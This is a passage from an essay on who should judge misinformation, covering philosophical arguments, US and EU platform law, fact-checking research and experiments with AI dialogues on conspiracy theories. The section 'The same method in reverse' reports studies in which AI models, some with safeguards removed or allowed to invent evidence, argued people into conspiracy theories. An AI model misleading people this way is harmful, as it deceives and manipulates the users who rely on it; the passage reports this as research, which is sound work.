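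In Myanmar the failure was that nobody intervened in time. In the summer of 2014 a false story spread on Facebook that a Muslim tea-shop owner in Mandalay had raped a Buddhist employee. Riots followed, and two men died. Police later said somebody had paid the woman to make the accusation. The government blocked Facebook and imposed a curfew, and the violence subsided, though it is unclear how much the block contributed. Facebook had hardly any reviewers who could read Burmese. In 2018 the company accepted that it hadn't done enough to stop people in Myanmar from using its platform to incite violence.

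Mill's argument allows action in such a case. In his next chapter he says that people may publish the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor, but the law may punish someone who says it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. The rumour in Mandalay was close to that, because listeners had no time to hear the other side before somebody got hurt. Few claims about vaccines or elections leave so little time for a reply.

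### Why the powerful make poor judges

*A puzzle of epistemic paternalism*, the article by Rory Aird that compares epistemic paternalism to a sword without a hilt, concerns false beliefs about COVID-19, though Aird expects the argument to apply to other subjects too. In outline:

1. There is some reason to combat these beliefs by removing false claims and banning the people who spread them.
2. Whoever does this should be in a good position to improve the beliefs of the people affected, and to do so reliably.
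3. Only large companies and governments have enough power to do it.
4. They aren't in a good position to improve people's beliefs reliably.
5. So nobody can properly use these measures.
6. So society can't effectively combat the false beliefs.

Aird's evidence against companies includes a whistleblower's report that Facebook knew its algorithm was promoting QAnon and did not fix the problem. Aird thinks a company's duties to its shareholders will override its users' need for accurate information whenever the two conflict. The evidence against governments includes the Iraq War, which governments justified with manipulated evidence, and the Chinese government's concealment of the Tiananmen Square massacre. Aird also cites the Brexit campaign bus, which carried the false claim that Britain sent the European Union £350 million a week, but this example doesn't fit because the bus belonged to a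 campaign group that opposed the government's position.

One could object that a government that silences its critics isn't acting for their good, so it isn't practising epistemic paternalism. Aird replies with the case of a heavy drinker who starts injecting alcohol. Strictly speaking, the drinker no longer has a drinking problem, but the trouble began with drinking. In the same way, officials who abuse a power to remove misinformation have it only because somebody gave it to them for a good purpose.

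Aird also suspects that the puzzle can't be avoided. If untrustworthy institutions encourage conspiracy theories, then a society with many conspiracy theories can't trust its institutions to remove them, while a society with trustworthy institutions has little need to remove them. This reasoning depends on distrust always having local causes, but a country with honest officials can still import false claims.

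The last step of the argument goes too far, since people can also combat false beliefs with corrections, labels and reliable information, without removing anything. The claim about bad positions is also too general. Facebook was in a fairly good position to judge that drinking bleach doesn't cure COVID-19, but in a very bad one to judge stories about itself. A company that removes nothing still has to rank posts somehow, and Aird's own example of QAnon shows Facebook influencing beliefs without banning anyone. The puzzle is therefore a better argument for limiting this power than for refusing to use it.

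In *On Epistemic Domination*, published on the American Philosophical Association's blog in December 2025, Harris describes the underlying inequality as epistemic domination, in which one party can control the evidence available to another, but not the reverse. Parents dominate young children this way, and the imbalance fades as the children grow up. Harris doesn't think domination is always bad, since parents and teachers often use it well. But he defines it as a capacity, so it exists even if nobody uses it. A platform that promises never to demote political posts, but could start tomorrow, still dominates its users. Access to other sources of evidence reduces the domination.

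According to Harris, obvious control makes people suspicious and sends them looking for what they aren't supposed to see, as China's block on Instagram did. Some governments therefore prefer "porous censorship", which makes unwelcome information inconvenient to find without banning it. Demotion on a social media platform works in much the same way, whatever its purpose, which is a reason to be wary of it even though it seems mild. Scientists also control much of the evidence the public sees, and Harris thinks they could reduce suspicion by being more open about their work and showing that individual scientists have different interests and don't act as a bloc.

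Dutilh Novaes makes a more political complaint in *The (higher-order) evidential significance of attention and trust*. She argues that Levy treats bad beliefs mostly as a problem about evidence and pays too little attention to people who pollute on purpose because it gives them power. Levy says in a footnote that such people can exploit the public only so far, because people notice how well they themselves are doing and voters turn against a government when the economy falters. Dutilh Novaes finds this too optimistic, and hard to reconcile with his view that people rely on first-order evidence for little outside their own expertise. Polluters can also interfere with the signs people use to decide whom to trust, so that reformers look like the dishonest ones.

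Dutilh Novaes's example is Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Before the vote, the incumbent, Jair Bolsonaro, and his supporters attacked the reliability of the country's electronic voting machines. The Supreme Court tried to counter the campaign, and a bitter political fight followed. She credits the outcome to a political system in which the three branches of government could still check one another, not to any improvement in the evidence.

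Levy concedes that polluters will fight back, but the objection also affects his choice of remedies. Reformers have to consider more than who would run a clean-up well today, because the same powers will pass to whoever wins the next election, as the CDC's change of position on vaccines showed.

### Five possible deciders

No candidate is good at everything. The table compares the most likely ones.

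| Decider | What it knows | What may lead it astray | Who can hold it to account | Who can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | A lot, through official experts | Officials want to win elections and hide failures | Voters, courts and the press | People who can prove that the government acted against them |
| Companies | What spreads, but little about whether it is true | Advertising income, and fear of governments | Regulators, and users who leave | Authors, usually to the company itself |
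| Scientific bodies | Most about their own subject | Loyalty to colleagues, and pressure on dissenters | Mainly other scientists | Authors, who can also try another journal |
| Courts | Little at first, but they hear both sides | Judges' own politics | Higher courts | Either side in the case |
| Users who rate notes | Varies, sometimes a great deal | Party loyalty and organised groups | Hardly anyone | Authors, who can ask for more ratings |

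Croce's view that expertise isn't enough applies even to scientific bodies, which look like the obvious choice for judging scientific claims. He imagines a brilliant mathematician who advises a student to work through a famous problem as though nobody had solved it, so that he will understand it fully. A week later she forgets her advice, sees him at his desk and tells him the answer. Despite her expertise, she fails to recognize what her student needs.

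Courts are poor curators because they are slow and seldom rule on scientific questions. They are better at checking the other deciders, because they must hear both sides and give reasons. Letting users rate notes avoids Aird's puzzle, at least partly, because no official or executive chooses which notes appear. But the company still writes the rule for counting the ratings.

### American law and officials' pressure on platforms

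In the United States, the First Amendment prevents the government from censoring most speech, including most false speech, but private companies may remove what they like. The difficult cases are those where officials pressure a company to remove something, a practice called "jawboning".

Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users sued over the Biden administration's contacts with platforms about COVID-19 and elections. In June 2024 the U.S. Supreme Court voted six to three to reject their request for an order against the officials. It held that they lacked standing to sue because they hadn't shown a substantial risk that an official's pressure would soon lead a platform to restrict one of them. Officials had played a part in at least some moderation decisions, but platforms had their own reasons to moderate and had begun restricting these users' posts on COVID-19 before the disputed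 contacts. The Court didn't decide whether the officials had broken the law.

The plaintiffs also argued that they had a right to hear what other people would have posted. The Court called this theory "startlingly broad" and said that a listener needs a specific connection to the speaker. American readers therefore have almost no way to challenge the removal of a stranger's post, though they may lose as much as its author does.

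In March 2026 the Trump administration settled the case. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)* explains that the Surgeon General, the CDC and the government's cybersecurity agency may no longer use threats of punishment to make Facebook, Instagram, X, LinkedIn or YouTube suppress protected speech. Officials may still give platforms information and say publicly that a post is wrong, which is sensible because a health agency needs to be able to correct mistakes. Neither side had much reason to contest the facts, since the administration had already condemned its predecessor's conduct, but the Louisiana Attorney General's *Victory for free speech in Louisiana!* presents the settlement as the end of a censorship campaign. The Justice Department (2026) announced at the same time that it had settled a similar suit by Children's Health Defense, Kennedy's former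 organisation.

Pam Bondi, the attorney general, said in the announcement that the department would "never waver" on protecting free speech. By then she was facing a lawsuit over her dealings with platforms. In October 2025 Facebook had disabled a group of nearly 100,000 members who reported sightings of immigration officers around Chicago. Facebook's moderators previously removed only five of the group's many thousands of posts and comments, and told its organiser that these didn't count against the group. Bondi announced that the removal followed "outreach" from her department, which had also demanded that Apple remove an app for sharing videos of immigration officers. Officials said the group exposed officers to danger.

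In April 2026 a federal judge found that the organisers would probably succeed in showing that the government had coerced both companies, according to Techdirt's *Court To Bondi* (2026), which welcomes the ruling. FIRE, the free-speech organisation that brought the case, reports in *VICTORY* that the government agreed to a permanent court order in November. The March settlement wouldn't have helped the organisers, since it doesn't bind the Justice Department.

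Nobody had accused the group of spreading false beliefs, so the case provides little evidence about whether curation works. It does support Aird's doubts about governments, because an administration that had condemned pressure on platforms then used it against its own critics. The courts eventually stopped the pressure, which supports Dutilh Novaes's point about separate branches of government. But the first court order came six months after the group disappeared, and many of its members had probably gone elsewhere by then.

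Governments can also put pressure on people who study misinformation. Law360's *DC Judge Stays State Dept. 'Censorship' Policy* reports that a judge temporarily blocked a State Department policy meant to fight censorship, because it had probably targeted people unlawfully for their views and their work on content moderation. When a court dismissed a separate suit against disinformation researchers in July 2026, Techdirt's Masnick argued that the suit had already succeeded in silencing people.

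### European law and Meta's retreat

The European Union's Digital Services Act regulates how platforms moderate content, but it doesn't make false statements illegal. When a platform removes or demotes a post for breaking its rules, it must tell the author why and offer an internal appeal. The author can then go to an independent dispute body, although its decision doesn't bind the platform. Very large platforms must also assess and reduce the risks their services create, including risks to elections and public health.

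Critics worry most about that last duty, since a regulator could use it to press companies to suppress lawful opinions. The European Commission's cases so far have mainly concerned other things. In December 2025 it issued its first fine under the Act, of €120 million, against X, partly because anyone could now buy the blue tick that used to show the platform had checked who an account belonged to. In Levy's terms, X had polluted a sign of credibility, and the Commission could establish this without deciding whether ticked accounts' posts were true. The fine was also for withholding data from researchers.

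In July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan for complying with the Act, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). X's owner, Elon Musk, is still challenging the fine, and the US government has announced it will join him, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

Enforcement of the EU's Digital Services Act in 2026 has focused mainly on children's safety and addictive design, according to *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, a review by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. On 3 December the European Commission accused Meta of failing to protect users from fraudulent advertisements, some of which use AI-generated images of public figures to promote fake investments (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission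 wants Meta to check who its advertisers are and make scams easier to report. Meta can inspect the evidence and reply before the Commission decides whether to fine it up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover, which is a better hearing than most users get when a platform deletes their posts.

Meta has been giving up some of its role as a judge of posts in the United States. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, announced that it would replace professional fact-checkers there with notes written by users, saying the fact-checkers had been too politically biased. Meta had demoted posts that its fact-checkers rated false, but it doesn't demote posts that carry a note. The change takes power from a small group of professionals, which should please anyone worried about domination, but Meta made the decision alone and could reverse it the same way.

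### Which safeguards answer which objection

Published rules can still be bad, but they help most with reducing suspicion and correcting honest mistakes. Critics could challenge Facebook's rule on claims that COVID-19 was man-made because the company had announced it, but people can't challenge a demotion policy they have never heard of.

A narrow scope limits the damage that a mistaken or corrupt decider can do. A platform could remove false claims only if they may cause serious harm before anyone has time to answer them, and only if experts are free to defend them and don't. That rule would have covered false cures for COVID-19 and, if somebody could check it quickly, the rumour in Mandalay. It would not have covered claims about the origin of the virus. But narrow rules that look neutral can still be enforced unfairly. Mill noticed that people who demand moderate language usually demand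 it only of those who attack the prevailing opinion. Platforms would therefore need to publish both their rules and figures on whom they penalise.

An appeal gives silenced speakers a chance to show that the decision was wrong, which answers part of Mill's argument. But speakers can't appeal a demotion they don't know about, and appeals do nothing for readers. Expiry dates on rules would help readers, because someone would have to justify each rule again as the evidence changed. In 2023 Meta's Oversight Board, which the company set up to review its decisions, similarly recommended that Meta reassess each of the roughly 80 COVID-19 claims it was then removing.

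The best answer to Aird and Harris is to have several deciders. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 disputed claims are false, and that a decider judges each claim correctly nine times in ten. Alone, this decider would remove 720 false claims and 20 true ones. If two such deciders had to agree to remove a claim, and they made their mistakes independently, they would remove 648 false claims and only two true ones. But two deciders would do no better than one if the second copied the first, or if both followed the same government agency, as platforms do when they all defer to the CDC.

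The 72 extra false claims that stay up are not the only drawback. Harris warns that when several powerful parties compete to control the evidence, people may end up with no idea whom to believe. Americans who hear one thing about vaccines from the CDC and another from the American Medical Association are already in something like this position. That is still safer than hearing only from the CDC.

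Dutilh Novaes's objection is harder to answer, because people who gain enough power can rewrite the rules, abolish appeals and choose who decides. Independent courts and a free press offer some protection, but no platform can supply them. Mill's worry about dead dogma also applies whenever a claim is removed, even by a fair procedure, because people can't learn why a claim is wrong if they never see it. A label or note avoids this problem by showing readers the claim and the objection together.

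## Answering false claims and repairing trust instead

If answering false claims reduces false belief as much as removing them does, nobody needs the power to remove them. Under Ahlstrom-Vij's burden of proof, whoever interferes must already show that people will do better than under the alternatives, so if answering works, that counts against removal.

American courts reason similarly about lies. Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, falsely told a public meeting that he held the Medal of Honor. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the US Supreme Court struck down the law that made his lie a crime. Justice Anthony Kennedy's lead opinion said that other people had already exposed Alvarez, and that the government could publish an online list of recipients. Such a list would settle who holds a medal, but it is less clear what would settle a dispute about vaccines for a parent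 who distrusts the government.

### How much fact-checks change

Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood ran experiments in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom for *The global effectiveness of fact-checking* (2021). On a five-point scale, reading a fact-check made people's beliefs more accurate by 0.59 points on average, while reading the false claim alone made them less accurate by under 0.07 points. Most of the improvements were still detectable more than two weeks later.

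The evidence on corrections of scientific claims is more disputed. In 2023 Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín pooled 75 studies and found an average improvement of 0.11 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) reject that conclusion in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, objects to such averages because pooled analyses almost always include badly designed studies. He thinks readers should treat the average only as "evidence that there are numbers". A health agency also couldn't learn much about its own leaflet from an average over many topics and formats.

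Even a successful correction may not change what people do. In 2014 Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist who co-wrote the *Nature* review of online misinformation, published an experiment with 1,759 American parents. Those who read a correction of the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism became less likely to believe it. But the correction also made parents with the least favourable view of vaccines less likely to say they would vaccinate a future child, perhaps by reminding them of their other worries about vaccines. In a later experiment by Nyhan and others, Trump's supporters accepted corrections of things he had said but liked him as much as before.

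A correction also has to reach the people who hold the belief, and it usually gives everyone the same answer. Two parents may both think that vaccines cause autism, one because of Wakefield's paper and the other because a nephew's symptoms appeared soon after a vaccination. A page about Wakefield's paper doesn't address the second parent's reason.

### Arguing with an AI about a conspiracy theory

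Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that debunking had failed with conspiracy theorists because believers often know a great deal about their theory and few opponents can answer each of their points. An AI model is trained on a wide enough range of text to attempt this.

In two experiments, Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo condensed the theory into one statement, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Some then exchanged three rounds of messages with the AI, which was instructed to argue against the theory using the participants' own evidence, while the others discussed an unrelated subject with it. The conversations lasted 8.4 minutes on average.

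Belief fell by 16.8 points more in the first group than in the second in one experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the other. When the researchers contacted participants in the first experiment again after ten days and after two months, belief had not gone back up. The participants had also become slightly less inclined to believe conspiracy theories that the AI never mentioned. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2 percent of the AI's claims true and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

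In 2026 the journal *Science* attached a warning to the paper that reported those figures. The researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset, as Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. In September 2026 Costello, Pennycook and Rand published corrected data on 2,044 believers, in which belief still fell by about 20 percent and the effect lasted two months. Nyhan and his students have also reproduced the result in two experiments of their own, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

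Other experiments extend the method to harder cases. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Talking with an AI reduced their confidence in those claims more than simply being told the claims were wrong, and the firmest believers changed their views most. ADL's *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* reports a lasting reduction in those beliefs and warmer feelings toward Jews.

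Uko (2026) reports in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* that AI conversations can counter conspiracy theories while they are still emerging. This matters because one argument for removing posts is that answers arrive too late. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes a test that began within days of the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump.

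### Which part of the conversation does the work

The AI is polite, patient and apparently neutral, and any of these might explain why people listen. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) removed one feature at a time in two experiments with a total of 2,193 American believers. The first experiment used GPT-4 and the second used the newer GPT-5.2.

| Version of the exchange | Average fall in belief, out of 100 |
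|---|---|
| **First experiment** | |
| Ordinary conversation | 10.9 |
| Participants know that the AI wants to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Participants expect a debate | 11.9 |
| AI informs without trying to persuade | 11.6 |
| AI gives answers about half as long | 13.8 |
| AI tries to persuade without evidence or argument | 3.8 |
| **Second experiment** | |
| Ordinary conversation | 14.6 |
| One tailored message, with no conversation | 11.8 |
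| Conversation about something else | 1.4 |

Removing the evidence was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. Without it, the AI turned to stories and appeals to sympathy, for instance by asking people who doubted the official account of the 9/11 attacks to think of the victims. The first experiment could reliably detect only differences of about six or seven points, so politeness or apparent neutrality may still help a little.

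The success of the single message suggests that a person could do much of this, given the right facts, but a family doctor rarely has the facts ready for whatever theory a patient brings in. The AI's success also doesn't depend on its reputation as an AI. *AI reduces conspiracy beliefs even when presented as a human expert* reports an experiment with 955 participants, in which people who thought they were talking to a human expert changed their minds about as much as people who thought they were talking to an AI.

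These results are some evidence against Williams's view that people hold on to beliefs their friends share because they would be socially penalized for changing them. Among participants who said that most people close to them agreed with the theory, belief still fell by 7.3 points more than in the comparison group. But the survey was anonymous, so participants risked no social penalty by moving a slider, and the experiment can't show what they later told the people close to them.

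The effect also had limits. In the second experiment, belief after the ordinary conversation averaged 66, still on the believing side of the scale. About 23 percent of those who began above the midpoint ended below it. The researchers recruited people who had already agreed to take an online survey. If one believer in fifty ever started such a conversation, and belief fell by 13 points in each of them, the average among all believers would fall by about a quarter of a point.

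### The same method in reverse

An AI that can argue people out of a conspiracy theory may also be able to argue them into one. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each of 3,996 Americans named a theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned the AI to argue for or against it. The table gives the average change in belief on the same 0 to 100 scale.

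| Model and instructions | AI argues for the theory | AI argues against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | up 13.6 | down 12.1 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | up 11.9 | down 12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | up 4.6 | down 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, allowed to invent evidence | up 23.2 | down 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, allowed to invent evidence | up 16.1 | down 25.3 |
| Grok 4, allowed to invent evidence | up 20.9 | down 18.5 |

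In the first two rows, truth gave no measurable advantage on average. With the safeguards removed, participants rated the AI's arguments as stronger and more informative when it was promoting the theory. But when the researchers told GPT-5.2 to promote a theory, it mostly refused or argued against it, and belief fell by 14 points.

Instructing the AI to use only accurate arguments cut the harmful effect by roughly two-thirds without weakening the useful one. Some harm remained because the AI could still choose true facts that misled, and a fact-checker reading the conversation line by line might find no errors. Tobacco companies also selected true evidence this way when they passed on only the genuine studies that suited them.

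Costello and his co-authors also reported a reassuring result. After each conversation in which GPT-4o had promoted a theory, participants had a second one that revealed it had misled them and rebutted its false claims. In the version without safeguards, belief ended 5.8 points lower than it had started. But these corrections came immediately and included an admission of deception, and a real propagandist won't provide either.

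Participants in the last of the four experiments also wrote imaginary social media posts before and after talking. Arguing against a theory cut the share willing to post in its favour by about 24 percentage points, but arguing for it had little effect on what people would post. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they suspect in private.

### Whether Levy was wrong about argument

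Levy holds that laypeople can't tell which side of a scientific dispute is right by judging the arguments, and so expects repairing the cues that guide trust to help more. The AI conversations are evidence against part of this view. First-order evidence tailored to a person's own reasons changed beliefs that many researchers had thought almost impossible to change, including among people who distrusted AI. In three pooled experiments, the beliefs of participants with fairly low trust in AI still moved by 10.7 points.

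But the participants weren't checking the evidence. Someone who reads that the steel in the World Trade Center reached 1,000 degrees Celsius has to take the AI's word for it, so they are deferring on many small claims instead of one large one. And when the AI made up its facts, people believed those too. So Levy seems right that people judge arguments poorly, but wrong to infer that arguments can't do much to change their minds. Which way arguments move them depends on who supplies the facts, and that is part of their epistemic environment.

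Not everyone believes what an AI tells them. In *Countering climate misinformation with large language models* (Wang, 2026), American adults checked claims about the climate with ChatGPT. How credible they found the claims and the answers depended mainly on the participants themselves, including whether they already accepted the scientific consensus. But *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study in which people trusted more conversational chatbots more, even when the information was badly wrong.

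A chatbot's maker therefore has much the same power as a platform that ranks posts. One line of instructions made GPT-4o far less able to mislead, and its maker could just as easily write one with the opposite effect. Answering people leaves every post in place, but someone still has to decide what the answers say.

### Training people in advance

*Prebunking* means warning people about a false claim or a manipulative technique before they meet it. For *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), Jon Roozenbeek, Sander van der Linden and colleagues made five short videos about techniques such as scapegoating and false choices between two options. In six controlled experiments with 6,464 people, viewers became better at recognising the techniques. The team then ran two of the videos as YouTube advertisements and, within a day, asked some viewers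 and a comparison group one question about a manipulative headline. The viewers answered correctly about five percentage points more often.

That result is real, and it was achieved cheaply among people who hadn't volunteered for a study. But people who can spot a technique may still believe false claims, and one question within a day can't show that the skill lasts. When Roozenbeek and others later showed a similar video to users of X, they detected no improvement in what people shared. Pisani and colleagues simulated prebunking in a model of Italian Twitter, using effect sizes from experiments, and the structure of the debate barely changed.

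Media literacy lessons teach general habits, such as checking a web address or looking for other reports of the same event. In 2020 Andrew Guess and several colleagues tested a list of such tips. It reduced the share of Americans who rated false headlines as accurate from 32 to 24 percent. The tips also helped well-educated Indians who were online, but had no detectable effect in a rural part of northern India.

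Some of this improvement may just be greater suspicion of all information. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Emma Hoes and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong that tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation. All three reduced people's belief in false information, but also in true information.

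Suppose a set of tips cuts acceptance of false items from 30 to 24 percent and of true items from 60 to 58 percent. How much these effects matter depends on what a person normally sees.

| Out of 100 items seen | False items no longer believed | True items no longer believed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 false and 95 true | 0.3 | 1.9 |
| 60 false and 40 true | 3.6 | 0.8 |

If all beliefs counted equally, the tips would do more harm than good for someone with an ordinary news diet. They would help the few people whose feeds are mostly false, so the lessons would do best if they reached those people, who are probably the least likely to sign up. The calculation also gives a reason to prefer specific answers to general warnings. Costello's AI told people why one theory was false, whereas an instruction to be careful applies to everything, including a doctor's advice.

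### Repairing the sources

Levy would focus mainly on making experts' signs of reliability worth trusting again. Besides his proposals for sham journals, he wants researchers to repeat one another's experiments more often and honest journals to publish the failed replications. Universities could make replication part of graduate training. He also favours *preregistration*, in which researchers publish their hypotheses and methods before they collect data.

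If twenty teams test a treatment that does nothing, on average one of them will find that it works, by the usual standard of significance. A journal that prints only positive results will print that one. Preregistration makes the other nineteen tests visible and stops a team from changing its hypothesis to fit its results.

There is good evidence that reforms of this kind change what journals print. Some journals now review a study's plan and promise to publish the result whatever it is, a format called a Registered Report. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens, 2021) compared such papers with ordinary ones in psychology and found that the first hypothesis was supported in 96 percent of the ordinary papers and 44 percent of the Registered Reports. Researchers may choose the format for their riskier ideas, but that is unlikely to explain such a large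 gap.

Another possible repair is for journals to rerun a paper's analysis from the researchers' own data and code before accepting it, as Nyhan recommended to Retraction Watch. That might have caught the error in the 2024 AI study before the study won a prize and reached the newspapers.

Hype is harder to control. Levy suggests that the United States and the European Union could make research funding conditional on responsible dealings with the press, with no exception for revolutionary findings, since they won't need the hype. He also thinks reputable scientists might refuse to work with sensationalist outlets, so that the public learns to expect only charlatans there. But this could leave the outlets' remaining audience hearing only from charlatans. Companies face a similar problem when they ban popular campaigners and followers leave with them.

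As Levy expected, better science doesn't automatically bring back trust. In *No Replication, No Trust?* (2020), Tobias Wingen, Jana Berkessel and Birte Englich found that people trusted psychology less after learning that many of its results had failed to replicate. Telling them that psychologists had become more transparent, or that replication rates had recovered, didn't significantly restore their trust.

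Candour about bad news may repair trust better than announcements of reform. Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues (2021) compared vague and open messages about COVID-19 vaccines in experiments with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Openly describing a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it, but it also raised their trust in the health authorities and reduced belief in conspiracy theories. An agency that wants the highest vaccination rate this month has a motive to be vague, but people will then trust it less in the next epidemic.

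Plain facts about how an institution performs can help too. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) reports that giving people evidence on the integrity of American elections produced large, lasting gains in Republicans' confidence in them. Those gains are worth having because the elections deserve the trust. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long argued that the aim should be trust in the trustworthy, not simply more trust. A campaign that had restored American parents' faith in the CDC by the autumn of 2025 would have made them more likely to be misled by its rewritten page on vaccines and autism.

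Many of these reforms are curation, since they deliberately shape which signs of credibility a piece of research carries. But they apply to researchers and publishers and leave readers free to look at whatever they like, so the objection that curation treats adults as unfit to judge is weak against them. They could still silence dissenters, though the risk varies by reform. A blacklist of journals could leave a sceptic about a vaccine with nowhere to publish. A Registered Report gives the same sceptic a better chance than before, because the journal has to accept or reject the study before anybody knows the result.
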